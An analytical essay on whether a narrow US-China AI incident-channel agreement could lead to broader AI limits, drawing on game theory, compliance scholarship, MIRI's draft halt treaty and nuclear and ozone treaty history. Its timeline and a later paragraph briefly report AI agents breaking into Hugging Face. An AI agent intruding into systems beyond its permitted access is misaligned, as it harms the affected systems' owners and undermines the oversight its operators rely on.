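For now, Washington and Beijing seem ready to make little more than a narrow promise on AI that each side can check. People disagree about what would follow from it. Many expect a small agreement to create the trust, contacts and habits that a larger one needs. Some who fear superintelligence think that only a limit on the most powerful AI would matter, and that the world has little time for anything less. Others want only a crisis line, because they think the United States would lose its lead under a broader agreement.

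### Starting small

In his proposal for the September summit, Kimmel suggests a working group that starts with exchanges of information that require little of either side and then "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, writes that nothing can replace direct dialogue between the governments, "even if it is quite modest at first". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects talks between the two countries to "build the foundation for everyone else", since some safeguards, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to apply worldwide.

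Several Chinese scholars also want to start small. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that one of them calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk. Sun Chenghao of CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, would extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. A CISS article suggests organising the dialogue around three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks. It describes misuse as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation.

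These people don't all want the same outcome. In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander accept that the two governments might eventually discuss red lines, after "a gradual process of confidence-building". But they don't want the talks to aim at a binding treaty, "or even shared norms". They contrast their view with that of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who hopes for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Bessent was vaguer in his November speech. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the need for "new areas of risk management" will grow as AI advances. That could mean more topics and no new limits.

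They also disagree about whether narrow agreements should aim to build trust. An article in China-US Focus calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and argues that limited cooperation is mainly a way to reach a shared understanding of risk. If so, a year of talks could leave the two governments better prepared for a larger agreement even if they trusted each other no more than before.

### Three theories of gradual cooperation

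In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for reducing tension between enemies. One side announces a small conciliatory step and invites the other to respond, but does not make the step conditional on a response. It then takes the step on schedule, where the other side can see it, and keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself. If the other side responds in kind, the next step is larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side responds in proportion and later tries again.

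Washington could apply this to AI without signing anything. It might announce that it will send Beijing a written account of the Hugging Face break-in on 1 February, then do so regardless of what Beijing does. If Beijing replied with an account of a Chinese accident, Washington might next offer advance notice of a large training run. The first step is hard to choose because Beijing may take it for propaganda if it involves no sacrifice, or may keep any valuable information without offering anything in return.

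Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how rivals can cooperate without goodwill. He ran two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by experts played a game against each other many times. In any single round a player gained by cheating, but two players who cooperated did better than two who cheated. A very simple program, Tit for Tat, won both tournaments. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move.

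Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on both players expecting to meet again. He also recommended breaking a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at any one step and each can respond at the next. But Tit for Tat works badly when players misread each other, because one accident mistaken for an attack can set off a chain of retaliation. The incident channel is meant to prevent such mistakes, so a small agreement of this kind could protect a larger one.

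Treaty negotiators often use a framework convention. Governments first agree on aims, regular meetings and a procedure for adding rules, and later negotiate protocols that set limits. The agreements to protect the ozone layer began this way. The approach suits AI because nobody can sensibly set a threshold today for a model that developers will build in 2029. Its weakness is that a government can take credit for joining the framework and then block every protocol.

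The three sentences on AI in the September texts commit the two countries to further talks but include no procedure for adding rules. Officials could create one with little effort, for example by agreeing to review the definition of an incident every year.

### Only a limit on the most powerful AI

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is based on the belief that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. It says that preventing the creation of such a system until the catastrophic risks are under control is "the only acceptable solution". Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and training with more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the 10^24 limit. An earlier draft,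 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

MIRI's drafters think a smaller agreement would fail because dangerous work would continue elsewhere. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others stop, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap on computing would not be enough either, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it, so the treaty would also restrict research.

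The same trend makes a limit harder to enforce the longer it is delayed. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If inspectors could enforce a limit today by watching every cluster of 2,700 chips or more, in three years they would have to watch clusters as small as 100. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it is possible. Over the same years, more chips would spread around the world and governments might build secret data centres, and a hotline would not slow any of these changes.

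A related argument is that small agreements use up political will as well as time. A president who has announced an incident channel can tell voters that he has dealt with AI, and officials have limited time to negotiate. The MIRI draft does not go this far. It lists AI hotlines among the measures that governments could take now, and one appendix describes how a halt might come about in stages. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then add secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs before agreeing to the limits. The draft presents this as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, but it clearly doesn't treat small steps as useless. It objects to stopping there or going too slowly.

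The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a milder position, proposing that officials discuss the pace of frontier development at the September talks themselves, along with ways to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

MIRI admits that the political will for a halt does not exist, so the two governments are hardly choosing between a halt and an incident channel this winter. A halt would stop developers from training stronger models, but criminals could keep using the open-weight models they have already downloaded, and someone would still need to screen DNA orders and protect hospitals. The argument for moving quickly is stronger than the argument against small agreements. If MIRI is right about the trend, nobody will be able to enforce a limit that takes ten years of smaller steps to reach.

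### A crisis line and nothing more

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank published a week before the May summit in Beijing, advises "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". R Street welcomes crisis channels, discussion of shared concerns and even work towards a consensus on military AI, because none of these would constrain American developers. It opposes enforceable limits because they would restrict a country that honours them, while a rival could leave the agreement or cheat in secret. R Street thinks cheating on AI would be especially hard to detect.

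Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. They argue that Beijing wants limits because it intends to break them while American courts make American companies obey, and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. They want Washington to deny China advanced technology and develop its own as fast as possible. The administration is closer to R Street. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May Bessent said keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing was interested in talking. A week later, Trump postponed signing a domestic AI order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026).

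Game theory gives some reason to treat a hotline differently from a limit on AI training. Both sides usually gain if a hotline works, and neither gains much by sabotaging it, so theorists call this a coordination game. A limit is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides are better off if both comply, but each does better still by cheating while the other complies. A successful hotline therefore does not show that a limit would hold.

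A cap on frontier models could also end the American lead even if neither side cheated. If American companies were six months ahead when they reached the cap and stopped, Chinese companies would catch up six months later. MIRI's drafters list this loss among the drawbacks of their treaty but consider it worth accepting, while Dodge and Hochberg do not.

But the argument that any broader agreement would mean losing the lead applies only to limits on developing AI. A ban on attacking hospitals, or a rule that DNA suppliers must check their customers, would be much broader than a crisis line and would not change the lead. These agreements have other problems, such as secret cheating.

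R Street also expects talks to grow, warning that "productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints". Kimmel hopes for roughly that outcome, while MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid it. If talks do tend to drift this way, supporters of a strong American lead have a reason to resist even modest exchanges, and those who want broader agreements may do better not to publicize that goal.

### Why keeping an easy promise proves little

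Some scholars of international law are optimistic because governments keep most of their agreements. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others argue that when governments break an agreement, it is usually because of vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances, so the remedy is clearer rules and technical help. Downs calls this the managerial school in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* and says its members consider formal enforcement almost irrelevant. On this view, the United States and China could keep adding commitments as long as they explained and managed each one well.

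Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which agreements to sign, and mostly choose easy ones. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that switches to easier music after the district cuts its rehearsals. A school board member who attends the concerts hears few mistakes and wrongly decides that rehearsals don't matter.

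One measure of an agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is shallow by this measure, so perfect compliance with it would be weak evidence that either government would give up dormant access to the other's power grid.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement, so a deeper agreement needs a heavier punishment. With an interest rate of 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

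They acknowledge that governments sometimes keep deep agreements with little enforcement, because new technology, new ideas or a change of government has made cheating less attractive. They think such changes have done more than enforcement to produce cooperation, but they complain that nobody knows much about how to bring them about on purpose.

### A shallow deal and a deep deal

A small calculation shows how one agreement can hold while another between the same countries fails. Suppose a government that cheats gains *g* once, and then loses a yearly benefit *b* for ever because the other side ends the agreement. Let *d* be the weight the government gives to next year compared with this one (it has nothing to do with the *d* for detection in Coe and Vaynman's inequality). The lost benefits are worth b × d next year, b × d² the year after, and so on, which adds up to b × d/(1 − d). The government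 keeps the agreement if

b × d/(1 − d) ≥ g

Suppose *d* is 0.6, so that d/(1 − d) is 1.5. The shallow deal is an incident channel whose warnings are worth 1 a year, and a side gains 1 by hiding an embarrassing accident. The deep deal is a limit on training powerful models. It is worth 3 a year, but a side that runs a secret training programme gains 1 for every month the programme goes unnoticed, and the other side needs a year to notice.

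| Agreement | Yearly benefit *b* | Gain from cheating *g* | Value of keeping it | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow deal | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| Deep deal, cheating found after 12 months | 3 | 12 | 4.5 | no |
| Deep deal, cheating found after 4 months | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | yes |

The deep deal is worth three times as much as the shallow one but fails because the temptation to cheat is twelve times as large. Ten years of perfect compliance with the incident channel would not change any number in the second row, but faster detection would. A small agreement that helps each side notice a secret programme sooner therefore helps the deep deal more than one that both sides comply with but that does not speed up detection.

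A change in what the governments value could also make the deep deal viable. If cheating still gained 12, the yearly benefit would have to rise from 3 to 8. A frightening accident might do that by convincing both leaders that uncontrolled AI is more dangerous than they had thought. MIRI's drafters are similarly counting on the political will for a halt to appear once leaders understand the risk.

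Linking the deal to trade is another way to reach 8. The total would be just enough if each side also stood to lose trade benefits worth 5 a year. But then a dispute over soybeans could end the AI agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the AI talks separate from export controls and other bargains. That would protect a modest exchange but give up a way to enforce a deeper one.

The value of *d* matters a great deal, and AI may lower it. A government that expects one side to win a decisive lead within a few years will give less weight to later benefits. If *d* is 0.4, even the shallow deal is worth only 0.67 and fails. This is Axelrod's point that cooperation depends on both sides expecting to meet again, and it gives people who fear superintelligence a further reason to hurry.

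The calculation also overstates the loss from cheating, because it assumes that the injured side never restores the benefits. Governments usually resume talks after a breach. If the injured side restored the benefits after two years, a cheat in the shallow deal would lose only 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, less than the gain of 1.

A country can still learn something about its partner when the partner keeps the first deal. Suppose Washington thinks it equally likely that Beijing's *d* is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.85. Only a government at 0.4 would break the shallow deal, and only a government at 0.85 would keep the deep deal if detection is slow. If Beijing keeps the shallow deal, Washington can rule out 0.4, and the chance that Beijing would also keep the deep deal rises from one in three to one in two. Those odds are still a poor basis for risking a country's security, and Washington learns nothing if it already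 knew that Beijing would keep the shallow deal.

### How a small agreement could help or hinder a larger one

A small agreement could affect a larger one in several ways at once, and each would leave different traces.

| Mechanism | Effect on a broader agreement | What we would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | helps: officials clear up accidents before they look like cheating | the same people answer messages promptly, even during a dispute over Taiwan |
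| Reputation | helps: each side learns that the other keeps costly promises | one side complies when it had good reason not to, and the other then accepts more risk |
| Detection | helps: shared records and methods reveal violations sooner | the time between an incident and its discovery gets shorter |
| Shared concern | helps: reports of accidents make leaders value safety more | leaders cite particular incidents when they ask for limits |
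| Domestic support | helps: agencies gain staff whose job is to cooperate | those agencies defend the talks when a new minister wants to end them |
| Complacency | hinders: leaders treat the small deal as enough | they cite it when they reject further proposals |
| Lost time | hinders: technology spreads faster than talks advance | each new draft limit is harder to check than the last |
| Backlash | hinders: one side decides that it got the worse bargain | legislators restrict further cooperation soon after the deal |
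| Fear of drift | hinders: opponents block small steps to prevent large ones | officials refuse to put anything in writing |
| Protective narrowness | hinders: officials exclude hard topics to keep the talks alive | the talks run smoothly for years with the same agenda |

Only some of these change the numbers in the calculation. Detection lowers *g*, and shared concern raises *b*. Contacts mostly prevent mistakes, which is valuable but does not make a secret training programme less tempting. Supporters of small steps who talk only about trust and habits therefore leave out the parts of their case that matter most for a deep agreement.

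Backlash is most likely if one government oversells a deal. NCAFP (2026), a working group on US-China relations, warns that agreements that look one-sided may produce more instability, and prefers incremental progress on less sensitive subjects to "big, flashy deals". For example, an incident channel could provoke a backlash in Congress within a year if only the United States used it to report its own incidents.

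The risk that officials will keep a dialogue narrow to protect it is harder to avoid, because it comes from the dialogue's success. If narrow dialogues last longer, as Godek and Elmgren argue, the officials who run one may turn away the topics that supporters of small steps hope to add. The two governments could reduce this conflict between protecting a dialogue and broadening it by leaving the incident channel alone and opening separate talks on limits, so that a failure in one would not end the other.

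A broader agreement could follow a narrow one without being caused by it. If relations improve in 2027, Trump and Xi might both staff the incident channel properly and sign a broader text, and the better relations could explain both. Evidence that the channel helped would be stronger if cooperation grew faster in subjects it covered than in similar ones it did not, or if cooperation kept growing while relations got worse. The strongest evidence would be a negotiator's account of a particular violation that the two sides would have missed without the channel, and of a limit that one of them accepted because of it.

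## What earlier agreements show

People who favour small steps often cite the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. In 1968 the same three governments and dozens of others signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them. This sequence fits the theory that small agreements lead to larger ones, but the later treaties might have been signed without the earlier ones.

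### From the test ban to the missile limits

Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the talks of 1962 and 1963 failed over the number of on-site inspections. Washington asked for seven a year and Moscow offered two or three. The two countries needed inspectors only for underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph, so they settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

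The test ban probably helped later negotiators, because it showed that the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude an arms agreement and keep it. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too, much as Osgood had recommended a year earlier. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in under two weeks.

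The Non-Proliferation Treaty also originated separately from the test ban. Ireland proposed the idea at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in 1961, before the test ban. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons more urgent. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Washington dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, and the treaty followed within a few years.

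The missile limits of 1972 owe even less to the test ban. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and by the end of the decade each side could count the other's missile silos. This made it much harder to gain from cheating before the other side noticed. In the 1972 agreements, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

The balance of forces had changed too. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles only around 1970, and it became interested in a freeze once that no longer meant accepting second place. This is awkward for Dodge and Hochberg's argument that China will be keen on limits because it is behind.

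The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could have caused all these agreements by frightening both governments. It explains the test ban well, since that treaty came ten months later. It explains the missile limits less well, since they took almost ten years, during which the Soviet stockpile more than tripled by most estimates. The test ban may have made the later treaties somewhat easier to negotiate, but satellites and the new balance of forces better explain the timing of the missile limits.

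### Where the tests went

The test ban did not reduce testing. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,456 since. The average rose from about 32 tests a year before 1964 to about 49 a year between 1964 and 1992.

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* also lists underground explosions separately from all others for each year. The following totals are sums of those yearly figures. They include the two bombs dropped on Japan but not India's single test of 1974.

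| Countries and type of explosion | 1945–1963 | 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, above ground or under water | 457 | 0 |
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| France and China, above ground | 4 | 69 |
| France and China, underground | 5 | 177 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, kept to it and moved their nuclear testing underground, where the treaty still allowed it. France and China never joined. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

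The treaty may have delayed a full ban by removing the main reason the public wanted one. Around 1960, researchers in St. Louis found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in children's baby teeth. A campaigner quoted in Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* says the resulting alarm helped push Washington to sign. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* describes how people's exposure to fallout fell towards natural levels once testing moved underground. Fewer voters then worried about it. Kennedy also had to win over his military chiefs, who supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing vigorously underground.

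However, the alternative to the 1963 treaty was probably no ban at all, because a dispute over inspections had already blocked a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments had carried out 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year, so without the treaty they might have carried out even more, many of them in the open air.

The three governments had already tried a smaller step. They stopped nuclear testing in November 1958 without signing anything. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded 59 devices before the end of the year. The United States soon resumed too, and 1962 became the record year for tests. The pause had not restrained either side's preparations enough to prevent this surge.

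A comprehensive test ban took another 33 years. Ploughshares credits the 1963 treaty with laying the framework for it, and the treaty's preamble stated the aim of ending all tests. But President Jimmy Carter's attempt at a full ban failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Negotiators succeeded only after the Cold War, and after Moscow had stopped testing in 1990 and Washington in 1992.

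The 1996 ban on nuclear tests has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 specific countries, of which eight have never ratified it and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that compliance could be verified. The Arms Control Association counts only ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. A broad agreement can evidently influence behaviour without being legally in force, although the largest nuclear powers had mostly decided to stop testing before they signed.

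### Why the ozone treaties worked

The ozone treaties are a better case for starting small. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, countries agreed to share research on the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and set up a procedure for adding protocols, but they did not limit any chemicals. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

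The evidence that the first agreement contributed to the second is unusually direct. At Vienna, the United States and several allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They could not agree, so the conference asked the UN's environment programme to organise workshops and reconvene negotiators so that governments could adopt a protocol in 1987, which they did.

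Scientific findings also helped a great deal. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The discovery created public pressure for action, although scientists had not yet proved the cause when governments agreed on the Montreal cuts. They proved it soon afterwards, and that proof explains the stricter rules of 1990 better than the convention does.

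The other change was that substitutes for CFCs became more likely. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Substitutes made the limits cheaper to meet, and companies had more reason to develop them once they expected limits. The talks that began at Vienna may therefore have contributed to their own success by encouraging this work.

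Climate agreements show that a treaty's form isn't enough to make it work. Governments used the same kind of treaty as they had for the ozone layer, agreeing on a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with limits for rich countries in 1997. But the United States never ratified the protocol, China had no binding limit under it, and global emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were far more important to the economy than CFCs, and cheap substitutes came much later.

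The United States and China could copy the Vienna Convention's timetable without agreeing on any limit, for example by committing to define a serious incident by the end of 2027. They would have more trouble replacing what a deeper agreement would take away, because an army that gives up access to its enemy's power grid has no equally useful alternative, whereas a company can sell a different refrigerant.

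### The 1998 pledge and what followed

The closest American–Chinese precedent is the unverified promise not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. Jiang announced it in Beijing on 27 June 1998, in remarks printed in the public papers of the Clinton administration (1998). Clinton said it would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*.

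China had earlier refused to make the pledge unless the United States also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In Beijing it dropped this condition, and Clinton said the American position had not changed. China thus accepted a narrow agreement without the broader promise it had wanted, which the United States still has not made.

The pledge spread to more countries. In May 2000 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty jointly declared that they were not aiming their weapons at any state. But the pledge did not lead to limits on Chinese or American nuclear weapons. Beijing suspended its arms-control consultations with Washington in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China's arsenal has since more than doubled, to over 600 warheads by American estimates.

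The pledge may not have caused the lack of progress. Russia and the United States exchanged the same promise in 1994 and went on to sign a new treaty with numerical limits and inspections in 2010. They already had an inspected treaty from 1991 to build on, while China and the United States had none. Since the same promise was followed by such different outcomes, it probably mattered little in either relationship.

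### Did Lima lead to Shenzhen?

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva, then made a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima and later reached a wider understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. These agreements look less like a continuous series of steps when considered alongside other events.

| Date | Step on AI | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first talks in Geneva | dispute over American chip controls |
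| November 2024 | Lima statement | Trump has just won the US election |
| 2025 | no official talks | trade war, then a truce |
| February 2026 | none | Washington adopts the phrase "strategic stability" |
| April 2026 | none | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 | leaders agree in Beijing to hold talks | summit also covers trade |
| July 2026 | none | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
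| September 2026 | AI Dialogue and incident channel agreed | CNN reports the error over the Chinese cargo ship |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Washington tightens chip controls |

The Geneva talks achieved less than their official descriptions suggest. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But four people who attended gave a bleaker account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report from just before the Beijing summit. They said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence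 Governance* (2025) also describes the results of the early talks as modest and Lima as the most significant advance.

Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the Lima statement in the same newspaper report as "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two countries could do something on AI. The statement also became a model for later proposals. According to two industry sources, people in the AI industry were advising the Trump administration to seek targeted deals like the one on nuclear weapons rather than a single sweeping agreement.

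The repeated phrase about human control is weaker evidence. China called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a year before the Lima statement, and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi said at the White House in September that AI must be "always under human control", but he may have been repeating long-standing Chinese policy. Both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding could come from these older positions.

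Sullivan's account also gives the best reason to doubt that the talks had continuity. He urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue but found that it "didn't seem particularly interested". Xiao found it remarkable that the two countries then went more than two years without official AI talks. When contact resumed, different people were in charge. An analysis from Fudan University notes that diplomatic, science and technology considerations shaped the 2024 talks, whereas, according to reports in 2026, the trade negotiators were coordinating AI. If small agreements work by building habits and personal contacts, most of those had been lost by then.

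The previous section suggested checking whether cooperation grows fastest in the subjects a first agreement covers, and after the Lima statement it did not. The clearest results of 2026 were a general dialogue and a channel for incidents, neither of which was in that statement. The three-country declaration in Shenzhen deals with nuclear weapons, where Lima should have had the most influence, but does not mention AI. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding extends the Lima principle to conventional war. So far this resembles the 2000 declaration on targeting, which covered more countries but did not commit any of them to more.

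### Alarm about AI, or a wish for calm?

Sullivan thought the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks", after Anthropic announced Mythos. His judgement carries some weight because he negotiated with China under Biden and might have preferred to credit Lima. The newspaper's official sources also said shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the quiet discussions before the Beijing summit. White House officials publicly gave the same reason for wanting a channel, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The Carnegie Endowment likewise based its argument for talks in May on software flaws that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found after experts missed them for decades.

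Mythos was a new product, however, and the actual accidents came later. The leaders agreed to talk two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot have caused that agreement. The idea of a channel was also older than the break-in. Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about an emergency line when they met Biden in California in November 2023. The break-in may still have made the idea more urgent. By the time negotiators met in New York, the Americans had a specific proposal for warning about incidents that threatened national security.

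The accidents seem to have caused enough alarm to produce a warning system, but not enough to produce limits on AI, which Trump still did not want. On the day of the White House summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. He still opposed regulation when he met Xi in Shenzhen two months later.

The other explanation is that both leaders wanted calmer relations and AI was one of several subjects on which they could announce progress. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that Washington had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for the relationship in February, two months before Mythos. In Beijing the two governments changed this to "constructive strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the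 U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

The Chinese list of results from Xi's September visit supports this explanation. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists strategic stability first and AI seventh of eight. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang Yi told reporters the contact between Trump and Xi had become the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship. He also said that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI and not guard against each other. These statements sound more like a message about the whole relationship than a response to an accident.

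Most plausibly, better relations made an agreement possible and alarm about Mythos put AI on the agenda, while Lima provided a precedent and perhaps some of the wording. A wish for calm explains why the leaders were willing to agree on something, but not why they chose AI, which had been missing from their earlier agreements in Trump's second term. Alarm about Mythos explains that choice, though it might have led only to accusations if relations had been as bad as in the spring of 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145%. Most of this evidence comes from American officials. An account by a Chinese negotiator could change the conclusion, especially if it showed that the 2026 talks had started from the Lima text.

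### What a few famous cases can prove

Famous treaties usually have a smaller agreement before them, because governments sign so many small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals signed 1,000 narrow agreements, that 30 of these were each followed by a broader one, and that no broad agreement came about any other way. Every broad agreement would then have a narrow predecessor, but a new narrow agreement would have only a 3% chance of being followed by a broader one. Even in those 30 cases, the broader agreement might have had other causes.

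The failures in this section are famous too, so they can't settle the question. One could add the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on inspections, or the 2015 cyber agreement, whose effect soon faded. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is harder to classify, since it worked for decades but stayed narrow. A count of successes and failures would mostly reflect which cases historians like to write about. The cases are also not independent, because the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile limits all belong to the US-Soviet rivalry, and the same crisis, satellites and leaders influenced more than one of them.

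A few researchers have used more systematic samples, but to answer other questions. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos analysed a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. She studied how governments design agreements, including how long they last and how members can leave, not whether one agreement leads to another. Her sample contains only concluded agreements, so it can't show how often talks fail.

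In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades. They found that these governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, which supports the idea behind Osgood's method. But most of the events were statements, visits and other everyday actions, and a government that returns a friendly gesture may still refuse to limit its weapons.

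To test properly whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones, researchers would have to list the narrow agreements rivals signed in some period, decide in advance what would count as a broader one, and follow each case for perhaps fifteen years. They would also need to compare these cases with similar pairs of rivals that had signed nothing. Even then, improving relations could explain both the narrow agreement and the broader one.
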